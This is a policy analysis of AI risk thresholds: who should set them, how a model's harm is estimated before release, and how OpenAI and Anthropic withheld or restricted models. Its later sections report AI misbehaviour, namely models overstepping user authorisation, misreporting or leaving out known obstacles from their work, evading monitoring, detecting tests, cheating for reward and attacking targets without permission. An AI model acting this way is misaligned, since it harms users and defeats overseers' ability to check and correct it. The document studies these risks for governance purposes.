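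The sharpest disagreement was over thresholds for training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Participants from private companies slightly opposed using these to pick out models for closer study (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). The two groups also differed on separate thresholds for open models (−0.42 versus 0.52) and on whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds (−0.08 versus 0.70). Only about a fifth of the participants who gave their sector worked for private companies, so these comparisons rely on few people.

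The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its 98 statements about them may have suggested that they are. Some of the 45 participants in a separate public consultation were more sceptical, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The survey is good evidence that experts distrust companies as the only judges of risk, but weaker evidence that a numerical limit would work.

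### Who should set the limit

The survey's results on authority were clearer than its results on numbers.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

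Companies have the best technical knowledge and the earliest access to their models. They can change a threshold within weeks when they discover a new danger, whereas a legislature might take years. But most of the people who would die in an attack are not their customers or shareholders, and a company that sets a strict limit loses sales to one that does not. Newman and colleagues compare AI with food and medicines, where governments long ago stopped letting manufacturers be the only judges of safety. They also doubt that industry bodies can be independent judges, because the leading developers fund them almost entirely.

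Governments have a better claim than companies to decide what risks the public should bear, since voters can remove them. They also know things that companies do not, such as which groups are trying to obtain weapons and how well hospitals or power grids would cope with an attack. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice because the risks fall on society and not just on the company, so regulators have better incentives to set a limit that is good for society. However, a government may lack the staff to question a developer's evidence, and Caputo and colleagues warn that companies may gain too much influence over the officials and auditors who are supposed to check them. A government that sees AI as a race against another country, or wants a model for its own armed forces, also has a conflict of interest.

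A mixed panel would bring in more points of view. The survey's participants wanted advice from academics (1.43), civil society (1.28) and companies (1.12), and to a lesser extent from the general public (0.66). Some worried that members of the public lack the technical knowledge to contribute. That is a good reason not to ask them how likely a model is to help with an attack, but it matters less when the question is how much risk to accept. A virologist knows far more than a bus driver about how a disease spreads, but has no special authority on whether a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is acceptable in exchange for better software. But a panel is slow, and a company can ignore it if it only gives advice.

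It may be better to divide the work among several bodies. An elected government could set the maximum probability for each size of harm after consulting the public. Developers could estimate the risk of their own models, using what governments tell them about likely attackers, and choose the cheapest safeguards that keep them below the limit. Independent assessors could then check the estimates. The survey's participants preferred accredited outside assessors (1.28) for this check over government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). This arrangement is compatible with Anthropic's view that outside bodies should eventually judge whether a developer's safety case is good enough. The European Commission can already withdraw a model, but it would still need a numerical limit to apply.

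National governments cannot fully solve the problem of consent. If the United States accepted a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a pandemic for the benefits of its AI industry, people in Kenya and Indonesia would bear the same risk without having voted for it, and might gain much less. Survey participants wanted thresholds to be consistent between countries (1.14). An international limit on the largest harms would be fairer to people outside the countries that build the models, and make it harder for a developer to move to the country with the weakest rules. But it would be much harder to negotiate than a national limit, so governments that want a limit soon will probably have to start with their own.

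## How the size and likelihood of harm are estimated before release

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can estimate a model's risk, preferably before its release. Chemical plants and airlines can start their estimates from records of past accidents, but no AI-assisted attack has killed thousands of people. An AI developer therefore has to break the path from the model to the deaths into steps, estimate each step and multiply the results.

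### From a model to a number of deaths

For a biological attack, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Analysts describe a threat scenario: who the attackers are, what they want, and where they would get stuck without help.
2. Testers check whether the model can do the tasks on which those attackers would get stuck.
3. Researchers estimate the uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not.
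4. Analysts estimate how many groups try such an attack each year.
5. They estimate each group's chance of success, with and without the model.
6. They estimate how many people a successful attack would kill.
7. They subtract the attacks that the developer's safeguards would stop.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five groups try each year and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without the model. The model raises this to 0.3%, and each success kills 5,000 people. Before safeguards, the release adds

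5 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 0.01 attacks a year

and 0.01 × 5,000, or 50, expected deaths a year. Safeguards that stop nine out of ten of these extra attacks would reduce the figure to five. (The baseline here is a world without this model, and a different baseline would change the result, as explained earlier.)

The estimate covers only scenarios that someone has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating the misuse of frontier models are still immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A developer that overlooks a serious scenario will arrive at too low a total, however carefully it estimates the rest.

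Releasing the model may also lead more groups to attempt an attack by making it look easier. If eight groups try instead of five, the release adds 8 × 0.003 − 5 × 0.001 = 0.019 attacks and 95 expected deaths a year, almost twice the first estimate. An uplift trial cannot detect this effect, because the researchers recruit the participants themselves.

Very different dangers can have the same average of 5,000 deaths per attack. If nine successful attacks in ten would kill 500 people and the tenth would kill 45,500, the average is still 5,000 and the release still adds 50 expected deaths a year. But the added yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people is 1 in 1,000, rather than the 1 in 100 it would be if every successful attack killed 5,000. A developer that has to meet a limit on large events therefore needs the whole distribution of deaths per attack.

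The effect of safeguards is easy to overstate. Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests. An attacker who rephrases the same request 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent and nobody closes the account. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, describes how the company revised a rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous content. If the safeguards in the invented example failed completely for eleven months, expected deaths that year would rise from five to about 46.

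### Errors that multiply

The number of groups, the increase in their chance of success and the deaths per attack could each easily be off by a factor of three, because attackers hide their plans and no one has seen this kind of attack. If all three are too high or all are too low by that much, the estimate of additional deaths, which is their product, will be off by a factor of 27.

| | Groups a year | Increase in chance of success | Deaths per attack | Extra expected deaths a year |
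|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every true value is a third of the estimate | 1.7 | 0.07 percentage points | 1,667 | About 2 |
| Every estimate is right | 5 | 0.2 percentage points | 5,000 | 50 |
| Every true value is three times the estimate | 15 | 0.6 percentage points | 15,000 | 1,350 |

The harm ranges from about $26 million to $19 billion a year at the $14.2 million value of a statistical life used earlier. If the model's benefits were worth $1 billion a year, release would clearly pass a cost-benefit test at the low end of the range and clearly fail at the high end.

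The extremes are unlikely, because all three errors would have to go in the same direction. Suppose each true value has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of its estimate, and the errors are independent and lognormal, so an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The total then has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 6.7 of its estimate, or between 7 and 335 deaths a year. The range may be wider, because the errors may not be independent. An analyst who overestimates how competent attackers are will probably overestimate both their chance of success and the number of people they would kill.

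Uncertainty also raises the average, because the range extends much further above 50 than below it. If 50 is the median, the mean is about 98, so a developer that reports only the median would understate the expected harm by about half.

### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Most companies avoid this calculation and set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. To derive a capability threshold from a severity threshold, a developer has to work backwards. Suppose the severity threshold is 1,000 deaths, and a release may add at most 1 in 400 (also an invented figure) to the yearly chance of an attack that exceeds it. In the simple version of the example, every successful attack kills 5,000 people, so every success exceeds the threshold. With five groups trying each year, each group's chance of success may rise by at most 0.0025 ÷ 5, or 0.05 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.15%.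 The capability threshold is therefore the level of ability at which the model makes attackers 1.5 times as likely to succeed.

The developer needs a test that can detect this level. Suppose an attack has four equally difficult steps and a group must succeed at all of them. A 0.1% chance of overall success means about an 18% chance at each step, and raising that to about 20% makes overall success 1.5 times as likely. To detect that difference at a single step with the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of finding the effect at the 5% significance level), a trial would need more than 6,000 people in each group. Even if the model tripled the overall chance of success, the trial would need about 800 in each group.

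No company is likely to run trials of that size for every model, so developers use cheaper proxies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, that has "red lines" for unacceptable risk, including lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework prescribes tests such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which consist largely of multiple-choice questions. A model that does badly on them probably can't help much with an attack, but a good score doesn't show that a model can, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than guiding a novice through it.

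A capability threshold also leaves out much of the useful information in the original calculation. If the number of groups rose from 5 to 15, the same limit would allow the model to make success only about 1.17 times as likely. The company's threshold would not change unless somebody redid the calculation, and most published thresholds do not include one.

Pairing the capability threshold with a safeguard threshold preserves some of this information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends such pairs. If a model reaches a measured level of danger, its safeguards must reach a measured level of effectiveness, and a risk model should show why that level is enough. In the example, the model adds a risk of 1 in 100 a year and the limit is 1 in 400, so the safeguards would have to stop at least three in four of the extra attacks.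 If the developer could not do this, it would have to pause.

### What uplift studies have found

Evidence on biological uplift depends heavily on the task researchers give people. Before it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had the model without its safeguards. Plans written with only the internet averaged 25%, and those written with the model averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as high, each with a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to its level of concern to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

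A good written plan does not ensure a successful attack. Active Site, a research group, ran a larger trial in a real laboratory between June and August 2025, randomly assigning 153 novices to do a series of biological tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

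This result is only partly reassuring about mid-2025 models. If an attack required four such tasks and the effect were the same on each, an uplift of 1.4 times per task would make overall success 3.8 times as likely (1.4⁴). The ends of the plausible range would make it 0.3 times and 47 times as likely. The trial was careful and, with 153 people, large for this field, but it leaves open whether the models would help or hinder attackers overall.

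Such trials also go out of date quickly, because they take months to plan and run, and developers have released better models by the time researchers publish the results. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 exchange in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company has very strong biological safeguards because it has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". He added that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. The blocked attempts are important because they provide some evidence of how many people try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

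Cyberattacks are easier to test because researchers can let a model attack a copy of a real system and watch the whole attempt without hurting anyone. According to Zhang and colleagues, a Chinese government-affiliated institute tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025 and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could use the models to produce complete attack code. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as the first language model able to find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically. Anthropic later disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside organisations during tests.

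These results are strong evidence of what models can do to software, but not of how much damage releasing the models would cause, which depends on who would use them, how quickly defenders would fix the flaws and which systems would fail.

A few researchers have tried to estimate these missing parts. SaferAI, a non-profit, applied the quantitative risk modelling method mentioned earlier to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its researchers divided each attack into steps and asked experts to estimate, from a model's scores on two cybersecurity tests, how the model would affect the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They also used language models to imitate experts. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each input from its estimated range and calculates the result. This produced a range of possible harm instead of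 a single figure. The results suggested that AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets.

The least certain step is converting test scores into estimates of real attacks. If experts believe that a rise from 20% to 40% on a test would double attackers' success, the simulation can be used to calculate what follows from that belief, but not to check whether it is true. Simulated experts don't provide an independent check either, because they learned from much the same literature as the human experts.

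### What the companies' policies leave out

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%.

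| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every best existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Even if companies copied each other's best practices, they would score lowest on analysis and evaluation, which includes most of the estimation described in this section. Copying could improve their governance a great deal, but even the best companies have little for others to copy on estimating risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored near zero on committing to look for previously unidentified risks, which is the weakness in the first step of the chain.

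The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. They scored companies against a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the scoring, so a low score partly means that a company doesn't manage risk the way SaferAI recommends. But the finding about tolerances doesn't depend much on the benchmark. If a company hasn't specified the risk it will accept, outsiders can't tell whether a new safeguard is sufficient or whether the company has relaxed its standard.

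### Safety margins and early warnings

A developer that waits until a test shows a model at the threshold has probably waited too long, because the model may improve with further training and, after release, users may find ways to make it perform better.

Suppose the capability threshold corresponds to a score of 60% on some test, scores rise by five percentage points a month during development, and the necessary safeguards take four months to build and check. The company then needs an early warning at 40%. If better tools could raise the score by another ten points after release, the warning should come at 30%. This margin covers only expected progress, so if the test is also imprecise, the company needs a further margin, like the buffer that Caputo and colleagues proposed for uncertain risk estimates.

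Several frameworks include early warnings or interim checks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use "yellow lines" as early warnings. A developer that reaches one adds protections and oversight before continuing. Under the EU's Code of Practice, according to Zhang and colleagues, companies must define at least one tier of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier. They also run lighter tests along the way, for example after a certain amount of training or when many more users gain access.

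If a company sets an early-warning threshold very low, nearly every model will exceed it and staff will learn to ignore the warning. The threshold should depend on what happens when a model exceeds it. A warning that leads to two weeks of extra testing can be much more sensitive than one that stops a training run.

### Who has to prove what

Tests will often fail to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The developer could then presume that the model is safe, or that it is dangerous, until someone shows otherwise.

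Proving safety directly is extremely hard when the relevant probabilities are small. If 30 people try to carry out a harmless imitation of an attack with the model's help and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. In the example, a rise to 0.3% was enough to create the danger, and a developer would need about 1,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below that. A strict rule that developers must prove safety would therefore keep nearly every capable model off the market, including many harmless ones.

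The opposite rule, releasing a model unless it is proven dangerous, is no better. A new model has usually had no time to do harm, and a lack of proof that it is dangerous may only mean that the tests were small.

It makes more sense to let the burden depend on the cost of the precaution. As in the earlier break-even calculation, a precaution is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the harm it would prevent in that case.

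Suppose the developer does not know whether its model gives attackers the uplift in the original example or none at all. If the model does give that uplift, safeguards costing $50 million a year would prevent 45 of the 50 expected deaths, a benefit worth $639 million. The safeguards are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 8%. Delaying the release by three months instead would cost users $100 million and, if the model is dangerous, prevent 12.5 expected deaths, worth about $178 million. That chance would have to be above 56% to justify the delay. If the true harm were at the top of the earlier range, 27 times as high, a chance of about 2% would be enough.

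A company should add cheap safeguards when it can't rule out a danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but it should require more evidence of the danger before withholding a model altogether. A developer should have to provide stronger evidence of safety before publishing a model's weights, because it can't undo the release.

Companies have not settled where the burden of proof lies. Until February 2026, Anthropic had an implied promise to pause, under which a lack of evidence of safety counted against continuing. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended dropping the promise as necessary for flexibility.

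### What outside reviewers could confirm

According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can make three main kinds of argument that a model is safe: the model is unable to do the harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were able to do it, or the model is unlikely to try. Inability is usually the easiest to support, since testers can look for tasks that the model fails, but this argument stops working as models improve.

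Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes three arguments about the risk of misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from several other kinds. The report rates the overall risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

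METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

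The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could check whether the argument held together and whether the public version gave a fair impression. They found a problem with the public version, which omitted examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. They couldn't confirm from a document that the models had no hidden aims, or that Anthropic's tests would have found any.

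Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers would have more reason to trust a favourable review if the company had no power to stop an unfavourable one.

Reviewers can find out more when they have better access. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research, which is a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

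The public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. If an estimate of 1.97 typically has an error of 0.2 in either direction, there is about a 44% chance that the true value is above 2 and the company has crossed the threshold.

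METR's earlier reviews show that a reviewer can agree with a conclusion without agreeing with all the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's February claim that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it did so because of evidence outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Part of the report's evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and its wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. Its main disagreement was over how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were, since a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

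### Whether weak estimates should affect a release

One could reasonably conclude that these estimates are too poor to use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. For loss of control, even the second step of the chain is therefore in doubt, and there is no record of past events from which to estimate the later steps. If a developer multiplied several guesses of this quality and reported a risk of 1 in 40,000 a year, the figure would give a false impression of knowledge. It could also draw attention away from better evidence, such as a tester's unease about a model's strange behaviour.

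A developer that refuses to estimate risk still has to make decisions that depend on it. Suppose a company turns down a filter that would cost $30 million a year and halve the risk of an attack. If it values each life at $14.2 million, its decision makes sense only if the filter would save no more than about two lives a year, which means the total risk is below about four expected deaths a year. The company has made an estimate, perhaps without noticing, and nobody can examine it.

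Describing probabilities in words can also make an estimate unclear. In its August report, Anthropic judged unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and thought it "somewhat likely" that it could mitigate catastrophic harm from such misalignment. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 and "somewhat likely" means 3 in 4, the chance that such misalignment exists and that mitigation would fail is 0.25%. If they mean 1 in 20 and 55%, the chance is 2.25%. Two readers could therefore accept the same argument and still differ ninefold in their estimates of the risk.

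Broad ratings also make mistakes harder to notice. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its assessment of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the alignment risk was "low" in the summary but "very low" in the detailed section. This was presumably a slip, but someone would probably have caught it sooner if the two ratings had been 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. For the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which gives the direction of the change but not its size.

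The reply is a good argument against refusing to estimate at all, but a range from 2 to 1,350 expected deaths is too wide to support an automatic rule. A developer can still use the range to decide which step of the estimate needs more work. If the range for the number of attackers is much wider than the range for uplift, another trial with volunteers will narrow the total very little, and the developer would do better to ask the police or an intelligence agency about the number of attackers.

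Separate estimates for each step also let other people correct them. A virologist may know nothing about AI but see that an assumed death toll is ten times too high. Some steps also produce evidence soon after release, long before any catastrophe. If a developer assumed that five groups a year would seek a model's help with an attack, and its staff blocked 40 such groups in the first six months, it would know that this estimate was far too low and could restrict the model while it rechecked its other estimates.

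## What actual decisions to withhold models show

When OpenAI and Anthropic have withheld models, they have relied mostly on test results and their own judgement, and once on a capability threshold. They have not publicly justified these decisions with an estimate of how many people might die or how likely that was. The decisions are still the best available evidence of how much harm it takes for a company to withhold a model.

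### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text with several paragraphs of plausible prose. The company published a small version but withheld the largest, along with the training data and code. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news stories, spam and abusive posts, or to impersonate others online, but it did not suggest that the model would kill anyone.

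OpenAI then published larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it gave some outside researchers early access to study misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. Going from small to large let OpenAI look for misuse of each version before it irreversibly released the next. The company made the decision alone and had no stated threshold to apply, because it did not publish a policy with thresholds until 2023.

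Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. They also complained that academics could not check its claims or work on defences without the model. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of computing. When OpenAI released the full version three months later, it reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the earlier versions.

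### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of using the model, the company had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance, and often also worked out how to exploit them.

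Anthropic feared that criminals and hostile states would soon have similar tools, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It gave no figure for the possible damage and cited no threshold from its safety policy in its announcement. Anthropic made the decision itself, though it was also discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. This gave defenders the kind of head start described earlier. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. For unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let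 it prove later what it had found without helping attackers now.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the project a departure from how companies had previously released such models. The list of launch partners is open to the earlier objection that vetting favours established institutions. Anthropic partly addressed this by letting open-source maintainers apply for access, but a small hospital still had to wait for someone else to find and fix the flaws in its systems.

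Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted to offer equally capable models widely once it had better safeguards. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5 to trusted partners, according to mythos.one, a website about the models. Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 lifts those safeguards in some fields. The American export controls described earlier then interrupted access to both for part of June.

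The company has kept this division since. When it launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it reserved Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). In October it opened a programme through which security professionals can apply for three levels of access. Most people therefore have a version that is less useful for attacks, while an unknown number of vetted specialists have fuller access.

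Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at around $500 billion a year. If unrestricted access to Mythos Preview had raised this by 1% (an invented figure), the additional damage over the nine weeks of restricted access would have been about $865 million ($500 billion × 0.01 × 9/52). Immediate release would have been worthwhile only if ordinary users had gained more than that from having the new model as well as Anthropic's earlier ones, which they could still use. The damage would have been spread over many separate crimes, so a severity threshold that applies to single incidents, like California's, would probably not have covered it.

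### GPT-6 Astra and its cancelled successor

A stated threshold did delay OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it was delaying the model because it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026). A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had told the White House voluntarily. The following week, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported.

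OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the delay. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explained that the Critical rating meant the model, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had isolated the model more strictly inside the company, made it harder to trick into dangerous answers and added monitoring of its actions. It also limited the most advanced cyber features (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Reaching the highest threshold in OpenAI's policy therefore led to a short delay and a restricted product.

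OpenAI's next decision was stricter, although the company did not publicly tie it to any such threshold. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what its user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). These faults are worse together, because users can undo the damage from overstepping only if they learn of it, and a false report may prevent that.

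Outside experts mostly approved of the decision, but they had little published information with which to judge it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a carmaker to sell. He also noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. A carmaker, by contrast, can measure how often brakes fail and must meet a legal standard that it did not write. Fazl Barez of Oxford also welcomed the decision, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it.

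Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed that OpenAI was probably right but argued that a private company should not be making the decision. Jackson wrote that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its internal models and that its rivals had strong financial reasons to take advantage of any delay. Jackson wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

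Comparison with a predecessor is also a weak standard if the predecessor has its own problems. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, attacked simulated targets without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Jackson. OpenAI had reported an improvement, with GPT-6 Astra receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both results can be correct because the tests were different, but they show how much the verdict depends on which test the developer uses.

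OpenAI said that it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model. According to the summary of the report in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring in some tests.

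This suggests that OpenAI got its models back to roughly the level it had accepted in September, though with some remaining weakness in honest reporting. Mowshowitz, however, thought similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground, since models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more capable. It met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and was OpenAI's first public release to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

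### Models that some staff would never release

A week later, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a wider dispute inside the two companies. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates said that many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release the most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted to keep future models inside the companies for good, or to stop training new ones.

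They worried most about controlling the models. Models that learn by trial and error can learn to cheat for a higher score, and the most advanced ones reveal less of their reasoning to the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Employees with direct knowledge of the models also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

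An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

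The report is poor evidence of how many people are on each side, because it relies on two dozen sources from companies with thousands of employees, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. It is still good evidence of a serious disagreement. The sources had seen evidence that outsiders have not, and they spoke even though many of them presumably own shares in their employers, which gave them a reason to keep quiet.

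Anthropic's reply is correct, though limited, and it weakens the case for merely keeping models internal. Mills wrote that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face. As explained earlier, restricting a model to internal use does little to prevent loss of control.

The public can benefit from a model that hasn't been released. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and anyone can now study the proof. Mills also described a proposal to offer outsiders narrower products for fields such as science and mathematics. This could preserve a large part of the research benefit at much lower risk, although someone at the company would have to choose which problems the model worked on.

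### A discovery that two companies kept secret

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also withheld results. They reported in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They told the US government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. The companies named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or exact dates.

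The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. They urged everyone to switch to those standards faster and brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Anthropic had treated similar discoveries differently in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. Judging by how it handled both sets of discoveries, Anthropic publishes an attack if nobody yet relies on the cryptography it breaks and keeps it secret if people do.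 This rule is sensible, and Anthropic can apply it without estimating deaths or financial losses.

The public usually loses less when a company withholds a discovery like this than when it withholds a model. Few people have a legitimate use for the details of an attack, and everyone else gets most of the benefit from a warning to change systems. A general-purpose model has millions of ordinary uses, and its users lose all of them if the developer withholds it.

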